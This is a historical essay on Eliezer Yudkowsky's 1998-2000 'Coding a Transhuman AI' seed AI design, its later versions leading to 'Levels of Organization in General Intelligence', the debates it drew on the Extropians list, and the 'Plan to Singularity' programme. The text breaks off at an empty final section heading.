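# Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI" and the early seed AI program

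## Where the document came from and how it changed

"Coding a Transhuman AI" is a design document for a computer program that would rewrite itself until it was more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, posted the first version in September 1998 and a rewritten one in May 2000. He called the program a "seed AI" and usually shortened the title to CaTAI. Two months after the rewrite he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's early plans for building an AI grew out of this document and its successors. Yudkowsky reused much of the document's material on the structure of a mind in a paper he published in 2007, but by then he had rejected its ideas about an AI's goals.

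### The Singularity discussion of 1998

The document's first readers were subscribers to the Extropians mailing list. Extropians were transhumanists. They expected technology to free people from ageing and from the limits of the human brain, and they wanted to speed up its development. The philosopher Max More had started the movement, and its members did much of their arguing by e-mail. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the movement's magazine had several thousand subscribers before moving to the web in 1997, and its sympathisers included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

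The Singularity was a favourite subject. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence, including very close links between people and computers and biological improvement of the brain. In the abstract, he predicted that such intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. People used the word "Singularity" loosely, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in a 1998 piece, collected in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, that it covered at least three separate claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superhuman minds appear, and that nobody can know what comes next.

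Robin Hanson, an economist on the Extropians list, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion on the list followed in September 1998. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), the notice Hanson sent the list in August, had limited the comments to 1,500 words. Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen, called the event the Singularity Colloquium.

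More also commented on Vinge's argument. He observed that most people who encountered it doubted that anyone would ever build human-level AI, but had little trouble accepting the jump from there to something vastly superior. More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that the jump would be immediate. Vinge's claim that the human era would end "shortly after" depends on an immediate jump. If machines reached human level and then stayed near it for decades, the world would gain many clever workers and the human era would continue.

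Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, an essay he wrote for the same discussion, called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about cognitive science and so had an answer. He set about listing the properties of a self-improving AI that would decide how far it got. Around three in the morning he realised that the list should be a page of its own. (His short answer to More was that an AI able to understand its own architecture would probably not stop at the human level, though he allowed that More could be right.)

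### The 1998 table of contents

Hanson welcomed participants to the discussion on 7 September 1998 in a message titled *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), where he named Yudkowsky as one of the two people who had posted so far. Yudkowsky announced the new page about seven hours later. This was four days before his nineteenth birthday, going by the date of birth in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

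Yudkowsky (1998) announced the document in *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, giving its size as 210K, perhaps thirty thousand words, and describing it as about half complete. He was posting a temporary copy for the Colloquium in case the finished page took another two weeks. He offered several alternative titles, including "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". "Power" is the word for a superintelligence in Vinge's fiction.

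The table of contents below the titles lists only the seventeen sections that Yudkowsky had already written. The first three deal with method: which techniques a designer may use, what a seed AI is, and "grounding", which Yudkowsky contrasts in the heading with symbols and "stochastics", meaning statistical methods.

Eight more sections cover the working parts of the AI, starting with self-enhancement. The next two describe "domdules" (domain modules), which are parts of the program specialised for one subject area, and the world-model that joins them together. A section called "RNUI" covers representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. The idea behind it is that a program does not understand a thing just by storing a description of it; it also needs specific processes that work on the description. When a list member later asked how a program could "understand" anything, Yudkowsky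 referred him to this section. The other four sections cover symbols and memory, adaptive code, self-awareness and will, and causality and goals.

"View from multiple levels" then covers the AI as a whole, one sample thought, and "The AI Advantage", Yudkowsky's name for what happens when one mind combines human-style reflection with a computer's speed at routine calculation. The last three entries are somewhat separate from the rest. "Self-swallowing compilers" appears to concern compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) working on their own code. "Interim Goal Systems" covers how an AI given no goals could find provisional ones. "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" is a rule against programmers building fixed goals into the AI.

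Three of the seventeen sections are about goals, and most of the rest are about the mechanisms of thought. "Interim Goal Systems" is number 13 in a series, but most of the earlier numbers are missing, so Yudkowsky had probably planned a good deal more.

### "Seed AI" and its precedents

Yudkowsky gave his clearest definition of a seed AI in an argument fourteen months later. Rob Harris, another member of the list, had dismissed talk of seed AI becoming a self-aware enemy of humanity and had likened the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* on 24 November that he had invented the term and that Harris had it wrong. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture, the overall design that the code carries out. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign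 itself again. The process ends when the AI runs out of hardware, or when it becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology and, with it, new hardware. Such an AI has to be self-aware, but only in the sense of having a model of itself. Yudkowsky explicitly set aside the question of whether it would have experiences.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes the seed AI as "initially dumber than human", a detail missing from that post.

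The definition makes the task sound easier than it is, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the word "understands". Matt Gingell made this point in September 1999, objecting that anyone who has written a program that can understand and improve itself in an open-ended way has already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, agreed at once and said that this was the entire problem of seed AI. "Seed AI" therefore names a designer's goal, whether or not CaTAI contained a way to reach it.

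Yudkowsky's claim to have coined "seed AI" looks sound. Harris answered that a philosophy list had been discussing "Seed AI" some eight months earlier, and that he had taken it for a showy name for artificial life, the simulation of living things in software. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had published the term before that discussion, but conceded that artificial-life researchers might have come up with the same words and meant something else. The September 1998 announcement, which has a section headed "Seed AIs", came out about half a year before the thread Harris remembered. The LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* also credits Yudkowsky with coining the term.

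I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, had already published the idea that machines might design better machines in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the passage and attributes the thesis to him. Good was also one of Hanson's 34 invitees in 1998.

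Yudkowsky added a starting point. Good's argument begins with a machine that has already surpassed everyone, and doesn't explain how it got there. A seed AI begins below human level and works on itself, whereas Good's machine designs other machines. More's doubt concerned the stage that Good's definition skips, between a machine about as clever as a person and one far cleverer. To answer it, Yudkowsky needed a specific design whose progress he could try to predict, so a 1,500-word comment grew into a book-length document.

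Yudkowsky could point to one working program, EURISKO, created by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. Some of these heuristics operated on others, so the program could revise its own search rules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI", or of any AI, and credited it with promising results in areas from game-playing to computer chip design. Programmers could not build on it because Lenat's source code was not available.

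The praise is generous by Yudkowsky's own definition, because EURISKO improved its rules but did not redesign its architecture. He knew this. In *Singularity Analysis* he described its inability to program new domains for itself as its great acknowledged weakness, and took that as a historical precedent for where a self-improving AI would get stuck. By August 2001 EURISKO had a smaller role in his plans. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) assumes that heuristics will be improving heuristics in the background, as they did in EURISKO, while the AI learns to form concepts and thoughts on top of them.

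### Versions from 1998 to 2007

Yudkowsky kept adding to the 1998 text. In September 1999 he gave Gingell a link to a 343K file, which still had "temp" in its name and was more than 50% larger than the one he had announced a year before.

Yudkowsky released the rewrite on 18 May 2000. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." This version was 180K, about half the size of the text it replaced, and he presented it as a beginning whose finished sections could stand alone. He had hurried to publish it before a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation focused mainly on nanotechnology. The notice he sent there, Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, describes a paper on how to build a general intelligence and the special problems of one that modifies itself.

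Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in late July 2000. According to Timelines, version 2.2.0 followed on 7 September, exactly two years after the temporary copy. Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete that month, partly because he had concluded from CaTAI 2 that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought.

The institute released "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI, on 18 May 2001, according to a Wikipedia history of the institute reposted on a blog as *Yudkowsky* (2005). GISAI is probably CaTAI 2 under another name, though the evidence is circumstantial. The title closely matches the description of version 2.0a that Yudkowsky had sent to the Foresight Institute, and GISAI came out exactly a year after that version. The two names also hardly overlap in time. In April 2001 people on the mailing lists were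 still discussing "CaTAI", and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, answered one critic with links to his new writing on Friendly AI (AI deliberately designed to be benevolent), which was in a folder called "CaTAI" on the institute's website. In August his milestones post gave GISAI as the background reading and did not mention CaTAI. However, the Wikipedia history presents GISAI as a release in its own right and does not mention an earlier title. It is harder to judge how much of the wording Yudkowsky carried over.

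"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", or LOGI, came next. Yudkowsky announced a draft in April 2002, first on SL4, a newer list for people interested in superintelligence, and two weeks later on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (2002) gave its size as 382K and said it would be a chapter in a book called *Real AI*. The Wikipedia history describes it as a more thoroughly developed version of the theory in GISAI. LOGI divides the mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation. The book appeared five years later as *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, with LOGI on pages 389 to 501 (Yudkowsky, 2007).

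### What survives of the text

LOGI was the only one of these versions to appear in print. The notes to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a mocking wiki biography, give the addresses of captures of two older versions in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine: the 1998 document and the revised CaTAI on the institute's site. Both captures date from 2 February 2001.

Outside those captures, the 1998 text exists only in fragments, including the table of contents. *Singularity Analysis* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction about where a seed AI would get stuck and a passage on what the chess champion Garry Kasparov could do with the computer Deep Blue built into his head. It also summarises the sections on goals at some length. Mailing-list posts preserve a little more, including a paragraph on David Marr in the exchange *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*. Yudkowsky credited Marr's layered model of human vision with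 anticipating the domdule.

These fragments show clearly what the 1998 document covered and what Yudkowsky concluded in it about self-improvement and goals. They contain much less about how the domdules worked internally, and little about the 133K that Yudkowsky added after the first announcement, because the table of contents predates that addition. For versions 2.0a to 2.2.0, the fragments are little more than the announcements and a few lines that a critic quoted in April 2001, so anyone describing the mind that Yudkowsky was designing in 2000 has to work backwards from LOGI.

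## The parts of the mind, from the 1998 design to "Levels of Organization"

Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts from 1998 and 1999 explain most of the parts named in the table of contents.

### Domdules and the world-model

A domdule holds codelets (small pieces of program) for one domain, such as causality, similarity or reflexivity. Yudkowsky explained this to Matt Gingell, who had skimmed the document in 1999 and objected that the design was ordinary AI. Gingell had taken domdules for stores of knowledge about particular topics, connected through a central world-model. There would be no domdule for cars or the French Revolution, but a causality domdule would contain procedures for working out what led to what, and the AI could presumably apply them to either subject or to its own code.

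Yudkowsky described the world-model as a way of viewing the contents of all the domdules together, so it was not a separate part either. If the AI considers a dropped glass, one domdule might hold the shape of the glass, another the fall as the cause of the breakage, and another the similarity to an earlier accident. The world-model is those linked descriptions. The designer therefore doesn't need to build a central store that every module writes to, but something still has to keep the descriptions consistent, and Yudkowsky does not specify what in his reply to Gingell.

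Most abilities would draw on several domdules. In July 1999 Yudkowsky described skill at optimising code as the sum of a causal analysis module, a combinatorial design module, a "heuristic soup" module and a "codic" domdule for program code, helped by analogies from other domains. He compared this to a corporation's division into specialties.

In 1998 a list member asked whether one simply adds a module for memorising and another for imagining. Yudkowsky replied that memory, abstract thought and reflexive reasoning would not emerge by themselves. He thought basic forms might be implicit in every domdule, while others might need their own. He also doubted that symbolic thought was possible without a module that examines a set of experiences and extracts what they have in common into a "symbol core".

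Reflexive reasoning is the AI's reasoning about its own processes, and Yudkowsky thought a designer would find it hard to leave out. If two domdules can reason about each other, the system is already reasoning about itself. A program that tunes its own heuristics, as EURISKO did, also has to track which of them work.

### Representing, noticing, understanding, inventing

RNUI stands for four abilities that Yudkowsky thought a mind needs in any domain. A small example program, not one of his, shows how they differ. It sorts a thousand names alphabetically, then loops through the whole list to find the name that comes first. The loop is redundant because sorting has already put that name at the top.

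An AI represents this program when it holds the list, the loop and the loop's result in a form its other processes can work on, so a text file of the source code would not be enough.

It notices something when it registers that the loop's answer matches the first entry on the list, run after run. So far the match could be a coincidence.

An AI understands the match when it knows what causes it. Sorting puts the earliest name first, so the loop cannot return anything else. The AI then also knows when the match would fail, for example if another part of the program shuffled the names between the sort and the loop.

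Inventing produces a better program. If nothing else needs the names in order, the AI can delete the sort and keep the loop, rather than make the obvious change of deleting the loop and reading off the first entry. With a common sorting method, that cuts the work from almost ten thousand comparisons, at worst, to 999. To make this choice, the AI has to know what the program is for, which the code may not show.

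### The codic cortex and the AI Advantage

Human programmers do all of this slowly, reading line by line. Yudkowsky thought this was because people have no part of the brain for code. In *Singularity Analysis*, he compared the way people write programs to learning geometry, or turning a solid object around in one's head, without a visual cortex. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive machine instructions directly, both while writing them and while they ran, and would not need a programming language.

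In June 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the AI needed "2.5D code", a series of features between the single instruction and the whole program, each built from simpler ones. He modeled this on David Marr's account of vision, in which the brain gets from a flat image to solid objects through an intermediate stage Marr called the "2½-D" sketch.

Yudkowsky illustrated the AI Advantage, the pairing of human thought with machine speed, by imagining Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him at chess in 1997. In the looser version, Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and blanks out for a fraction of a second while the machine checks a million moves. In the closer version, he doesn't notice a search because each position he looks at already reflects a million possibilities, and he thinks straight away of the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. A programmer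 with the same advantage could watch large stretches of code execute and would find debugging very easy. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level.

The picture of Kasparov combined with Deep Blue assumes human-level thought and does not explain how to build it. Chess also suits the combination unusually well, because the rules are fixed and Deep Blue can examine a position without information about what anyone wants. A programmer trying to judge whether a program meets its users' needs has no similarly well-defined question to give to a fast search.

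### The May 2000 debate

Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the Extropians list, raised a similar problem two days after version 2.0a appeared. An optimising compiler already speeds up a program by recognising local patterns in it. Finney doubted that a codic cortex could do more than this, because going further takes a deep understanding of what the code is for, which an "unintelligent brain fragment" would not have.

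Dan Fabulich conceded that the fragment could do some of the work, but said the rest of the mind would have to give it something to do. He quoted a passage from CaTAI in which Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is modular, so an AI can take one module, treat it as an isolated process and improve its performance without facing the vague task of "making myself more intelligent". Fabulich also wondered whether Yudkowsky was claiming only that transhuman AI is the easy part once somebody has hand-coded an AI, and acknowledged that people could strongly doubt even that.

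Finney asked again, more simply, what the cortex would do and how powerful and intelligent it was supposed to be. Billy Brown thought nobody had given an informative answer and offered a list of tools. An AI could start out programming as people do, then gain a dedicated system for modelling software components, a converter from machine code into those models, and a library of code generators. It could hold more in short-term memory than the five to seven items a person can. It could also run several evolutionary systems for breeding useful code and give computer time to whichever had the best record. Engineers could add these tools one at a time, and each would help a little.

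Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, insisted that a codic cortex "sees" code, in exactly the sense that the visual cortex sees, and does not write it. The visual cortex picks out the edge of a knife as a contrast in the image, and thoughts about what sharpness is good for come later. In the same way, a codic cortex might register that a line of code uses a pointer (a stored memory address) without first checking whether the pointer is empty. He suggested that such perceptions could be built up by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of what it does. Concepts such as "this plays tic-tac-toe" would form afterwards, outside the cortex, and only then could the AI imagine new code to fit them. He added that Deep Blue had no chess cortex, because it did not notice recurring features in its own search.

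This largely grants Finney's point. Yudkowsky wrote that a sensory modality "by itself is helpless", so the understanding of purpose has to come from the rest of the mind, which nobody had built. He had explained what kind of thing the cortex was, but not how powerful it would be. His sampling method was concrete enough for a programmer to try in 2000, but nobody in the exchange reported trying it. Brown's proposal is easier to assess because each tool is useful by itself. However, the proposal is not a defence of Yudkowsky's idea, because Brown's cortex writes code and Yudkowsky's does not.

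Eugene Leitl objected to designing the code by hand at all. Evolutionary programs had produced circuits on reconfigurable chips that did limited tasks and were far more compact than human designs, and Darwinian evolution was the only method known to have produced intelligence. Randomly altered machine code nearly always crashes, so Leitl wanted to start by evolving the procedures that make the alterations. Programmers would test these procedures inside a simulated computer, discard the ones that crashed and let the rest modify one another. Leitl admitted that evolved circuits did not yet scale to complex tasks and that he had not read CaTAI.

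Evolved code is also opaque, as Leitl acknowledged, which is a drawback for an AI meant to read and redesign itself. Yudkowsky wanted material that both the programmers and the AI could understand. Leitl could fairly reply that the brain is opaque and still works. Neither man had a system to offer as evidence, so the exchange didn't settle which approach was better.

*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a later article from the Foresight Institute, sided with Finney. It concedes that computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping in programming, but argues that the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. Because that takes the whole mind, the article considers it unlikely that a special organ could program far better than the mind does everything else. This argument is strong against a cortex that replaces general intelligence but weaker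 against one that only supplies perceptions, since physicists rely on vision even though it doesn't do physics.

### From modules to levels

Jim Fehlinger, another list member, thought the trouble went deeper. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Fehlinger (2001) compared passages from CaTAI 2.2 and found two incompatible views of the mind. In some passages, Yudkowsky rejected classical AI, in which a program stores a token named "light-bulb" and its programmers suppose that it knows about light bulbs. In others, he still treated the mind as something a programmer could write down. Fehlinger suspected that Yudkowsky clung to source code because self-improvement required it, as a codic cortex needs code to look at and a brain may have nothing like code.

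Yudkowsky called the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks a false dichotomy. He proposed that intelligence is built from thoughts, thoughts from structures of concepts, concepts from sensory modalities, and modalities from code. When Fehlinger called this too static, Yudkowsky replied that there were four layers of behaviour above the code, each with its own rules, though he did not really address the point about source code. The code and the four layers above it are the five levels of LOGI, which he announced a year later.

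LOGI bases the stack on the evolutionary psychology of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who treat the mind as a set of evolved adaptations. Complex machinery has to be nearly universal within a species. If five parts of the eye each depended on an independent gene that only a fifth of people carried, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Yudkowsky inferred that AI researchers should focus more on the vast machinery that all humans share, and that separates them from amoebas, than on what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

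Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's disappointing history on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallelism, would explain intelligence. Physicists look for simple laws underneath complicated events. Evolution doesn't favor simplicity, so a mind is more like a body, which dies without its heart rather than just working less efficiently.

The evolutionary argument supports the claim that human intelligence has many interdependent parts, but it doesn't show that an AI needs the same ones. Yudkowsky accepted this, calling evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". A human designer can plan ahead, so an AI could begin as a crude but complete mind and grow more complex, whereas human ancestors had complicated brains long before they had general intelligence. He defended sensory modalities partly on the grounds that AI without them had failed, but admitted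 that the same could be said of AI that doesn't walk on two legs, so the case for them rests on the functions he thought they serve.

### One thought through the five levels

LOGI's main example, which Yudkowsky had already used in CaTAI, is a request to picture a triangular light bulb. He reports that in under a second he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. An AI built on his theory would need all five levels to form such an image and use it.

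The code level contains only programs and data, and nothing in it represents a light bulb. To warn about this level, Yudkowsky imagined a research team that does not know how computers add. The team tries to store every sum as a separate fact, which takes eighteen billion billion entries for 32-bit numbers. A processor needs none of these entries because it calculates each sum from the digits. He thought AI researchers had made the same mistake with common sense by storing vast numbers of facts about things that a mind could picture.

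The next level is the sensory modalities, which extract features such as edges, surfaces and colours. To produce mental images, they must also run in reverse, using "feature controllers" to turn a high-level instruction such as "make it pyramidal" into visual detail. Neuroscientists had not established that these controllers exist. Yudkowsky pointed to the cat's brain, where fibres running from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it outnumber the forward fibres by about ten to one. This fits his theory, but he noted many competing explanations.

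Modalities also let a mind recognise the same thing under different conditions, as when a person sees that a tilted chess pawn is still the same pawn. For code, Yudkowsky's test was whether a modality could perceive two programs for the Fibonacci numbers, one recursive and one iterative, as "the same piece of code". The test is harder than it looks because the programs can take very different numbers of steps. To find the fortieth number, the simple recursive program makes over 300 million calls to itself, while the iterative one takes about forty steps. An AI trying to improve code must see both that the programs match and that they differ in this way.

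"Triangular" and "light bulb" are concepts, which the AI has to learn. Yudkowsky explained how it could do so with a simpler concept, "red". An AI must find which objects open a lock, and the right ones are all red. Their colours cluster tightly, so the AI stores the centre and spread of the cluster as a "concept kernel". It can then use the kernel to recognise red things and to turn an imagined lemon red. A full solution must support both uses, combine with other kernels and be learnable from experience. Yudkowsky called meeting all these demands at once the fundamental challenge. He acknowledged that clustering on one feature does not meet it. Such clustering cannot even detect a relation between two features.

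A thought combines concepts for one occasion. When the AI applies "triangular" to "light bulb", it imagines a pyramid, because a triangle is flat and a light bulb is three-dimensional. It then rounds the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. Deliberation is a sequence of such thoughts directed at a goal. If the goal were to design a lamp for a narrow corner, the AI might picture the pyramid, see that it doesn't fit and try another shape.

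### What changed between the versions

Domdules mostly became sensory modalities, but causality was a domdule and is not a sense. LOGI uses another word, "brainware", for built-in parts that have little to do with the senses. The symbol core became the concept kernel. Yudkowsky now avoided the word "symbol" when explaining concepts because AI researchers associated it with bare tokens. His account of the codic cortex follows the same order as RNUI, with noticing first, then concepts, then new code, though RNUI is not one of the levels.

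Part of the evolutionary argument at the front of LOGI was already in CaTAI 2.2, which describes human mental features as "complex functional adaptations" in the passages Fehlinger quoted. As far as the fragments allow a comparison, LOGI's main additions are the references to brain research and a fuller account of how concepts form.

The codic cortex changed most. In 1999 Yudkowsky told a list member that an AI needed no artificial environment to learn in, because it was already native to code, the richest environment available. CaTAI 2.2 included a small simulated world of billiard balls. By 2002 he recommended that an early AI learn in simulated worlds, and he suggested billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board and code as the first modalities, in increasing order of difficulty. Elsewhere in LOGI he wrote that a modality for code was probably out of reach in the early stages. The AI would therefore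 start without the sense meant to make it a gifted programmer, and its human programmers would have more to do before it could take over from them.

Nobody had tested the theory by building it. LOGI's accounts of modalities and concepts draw on other people's experiments, on introspection and on imagined AIs, and describe no working system of Yudkowsky's. In August 2001 Yudkowsky said the project's first milestone was getting the parts to work in isolation, and the next was getting them to produce a single thought, planned in advance by the programmers. In their introduction to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that some of the book's chapters came close to pure theory, and that description fits LOGI.

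## How the AI was to improve itself, and the plan to build it

Yudkowsky had no working AI to observe, so his account of how one would improve itself is an argument about three quantities. He made this argument in *Singularity Analysis*, and most of his later writing on the subject builds on it.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Power is the AI's computing power, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of that power. Together they determine its intelligence. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

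At first, the AI's self-improvement would do little to increase its computing power. Yudkowsky assumed that in the short term this power would be constant or have a ceiling, even if the ceiling was the whole Internet. It would rise over months as chips improved, and rise sharply only once the AI was clever enough to design better circuits or help develop nanotechnology.

The AI reaches a bottleneck when extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, so the gains shrink until self-improvement stops. It reaches the Transcend Point when each gain in intelligence produces another at least as large, or still large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky thought a stalled AI might get past some bottlenecks by running slower and searching more widely, but this might not work if the problem lay deep in its architecture.

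He gave no formula for the size of the gains. A simple series, not his own, illustrates why the size matters. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In a real system, r would change as the AI used up easy improvements or discovered new kinds. The series also leaves out time. An AI with an r of 1 would never stop improving, but each step might take a year.

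In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, fifteen years later, Yudkowsky put the same question in terms of Fermi's 1942 Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The pile ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not come out late. In the analogy, having to wait for new chip factories would slow an AI's improvement as the late neutrons slowed the pile, while an AI that could improve by rewriting its software would avoid that delay.

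The paper also describes how the process could fizzle if an AI's returns grew only with the logarithm of the work it put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those raises the return to only 6.91. Yudkowsky expected much better returns, but he presented their size as an open problem and said that researchers did not have a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

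### The reply to More

Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to something vastly superior. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would probably get stuck earlier, before it could understand its own architecture. At that stage it could "only optimize optimizers", speeding up the parts it had but not designing new abilities, which is where EURISKO had stopped. Once it understood its architecture, it could redesign everything, and Yudkowsky expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and quickly pass it.

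He then gave a stronger version of More's argument. All humans have roughly the same intelligence. That could be a coincidence, or it could mark a bottleneck that any mind would hit, in which case the human level is a sensible guess for where AIs will stop too. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument was supported by his own "Algernon's Law", the rule that if a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would already have made it.

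Yudkowsky replied that people do not wire their own brains. Genes direct the wiring, and that process doesn't improve when a person becomes smarter. Humans have therefore never been in the kind of loop he was describing, so the level of intelligence they evolved is little evidence of where a self-redesigning AI would stall.

He also considered two cases that depend on hardware. In the first, the crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. By the time it learns to run as efficiently as a brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to match its original intelligence and can use the other 99% to grow. In the second, human programmers are more efficient than the brain's own wiring process, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's power. It then has no spare power and may have no easy improvements left, so it could stay at the human level for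 years, through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought it would eventually get past that level and wrote, "I think ten years is the upper limit."

The argument about brain wiring removes the main reason to expect the AI to stop at exactly the human level, but it does not show that the AI would pass that level quickly. That would require large gains once the AI understood its architecture, and Yudkowsky had no measurements of those gains. His one precedent for a bottleneck at architecture was EURISKO, and he wrote that it was "just a guess" that this bottleneck would be the last. He did not derive the ten-year limit either. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, the AI would have about a hundred times its initial computing power after ten years, which would be plenty under some assumptions but nearly useless if returns were logarithmic. He said several times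 that More could be right.

### What "Levels of Organization" added

By 2002 Yudkowsky was more careful about the early stages. Part III of LOGI separates two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, the improver stays the same while the stock of material it works on grows. In human culture, for example, each discovery makes further discoveries easier, but people today have essentially the same brains as cave painters did. In the strong kind, the improvements also make the improver better, and a seed AI would be the only known case.

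Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would start out nearly helpless, whereas culture had fully intelligent humans behind it from the beginning. He therefore didn't conclude that a seed AI would progress at least as fast as culture has. Self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because programmers would have to build a fair amount of general intelligence by hand before it did anything useful.

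Yudkowsky set out stages, which he called epochs, for judging an AI's progress. At first the AI understands code at the level of an optimising compiler. Next it can recognise that two different ways of storing a list do the same job. Later it can connect an algorithm to a simple measure of how well its own thinking works, and so invent and test alternatives. In the last epoch it understands how a piece of code contributes to its intelligence as a whole. A separate scale compares the AI's contribution with that of its programmers. It runs from negligible to the point where the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Yudkowsky ended the formal list there because, he said, later stages were close to taboo in AI research, but he went on to discuss them.

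Yudkowsky now argued that an AI would stay at human level for long only by coincidence. Humans are the first species on Earth clever enough to do computer science, and nothing suggests that they are at a natural limit. An AI would run on different hardware and have different strengths, so it would remain at human level only if every route to further improvement closed at exactly that level. This is a good argument against a permanent stop but a weaker one against slow progress, since an AI that improves a little each year could spend decades near human level without any coincidence. To rule that out, he needed strong self-improvement to be fast, and he compared it to a row of dominoes in which each improvement knocks over the next. He conceded that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that.

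### "The Plan to Singularity"

In June 1999, a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he first had to make sure there would be hardware that could run it and programmers who could code it. He was designing a programming language instead. He worried that ordinary software no longer gave people a reason to buy faster computers, and that chip-making would suffer as a result.

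*The Plan to Singularity* turned this into a full programme, with a deadline set by nanotechnology. Yudkowsky estimated that, if nobody made a special effort, the even-odds date would be 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world soon after they became possible, unless a superhuman intelligence prevented it. AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years early, so the target was 2010, "with 2005 being preferable".

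Yudkowsky's dates were guesses, partly adapted from a prediction by Eric Drexler, and he admitted that he found it hard to picture how nanotechnology would actually lead to catastrophe. But the deadline shaped the whole plan. He thought a single team would be too slow, so he wanted to start an industry, much as the Web had grown from a few shared standards.

The industry's product would be Aicore, an open-source framework for adding AI to ordinary programs. A programmer who wanted software to analyse a company's cash flow would write one domdule describing how cash flow behaves. Aicore would supply the general reasoning about causes, goals and similarities. Yudkowsky hoped businesses would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and that their programmers would then improve it for their own reasons. Aicore One was to be a cut-down version of Elisson, the AI described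 in CaTAI, and would not be able to alter itself or learn new domains on its own.

Flare, the programming language, was to store programs and their data in XML, a text format of nested, labelled pieces. Anyone can add a new label without breaking what is already there, so an AI could label a line of code with what it had noticed, such as the line's purpose or a likely bug. In later stages, Aicore would learn to translate between Flare, other languages and machine code. It could then read and optimise all of its own code, and the programmers would develop it into Elisson. If Elisson showed signs of being able to improve itself to transhuman intelligence, the project would quietly rent the best available supercomputer and run it there.

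Yudkowsky thought $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would fund it for three years, with one programmer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. He did not expect Aicore to have many users for four years, which left six years of the schedule for everything else, including the self-redesigning mind. He called his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He wrote that Aicore One was "simply an idea". Flare had more than half a megabyte of notes but no finished design.

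### Revision and milestones

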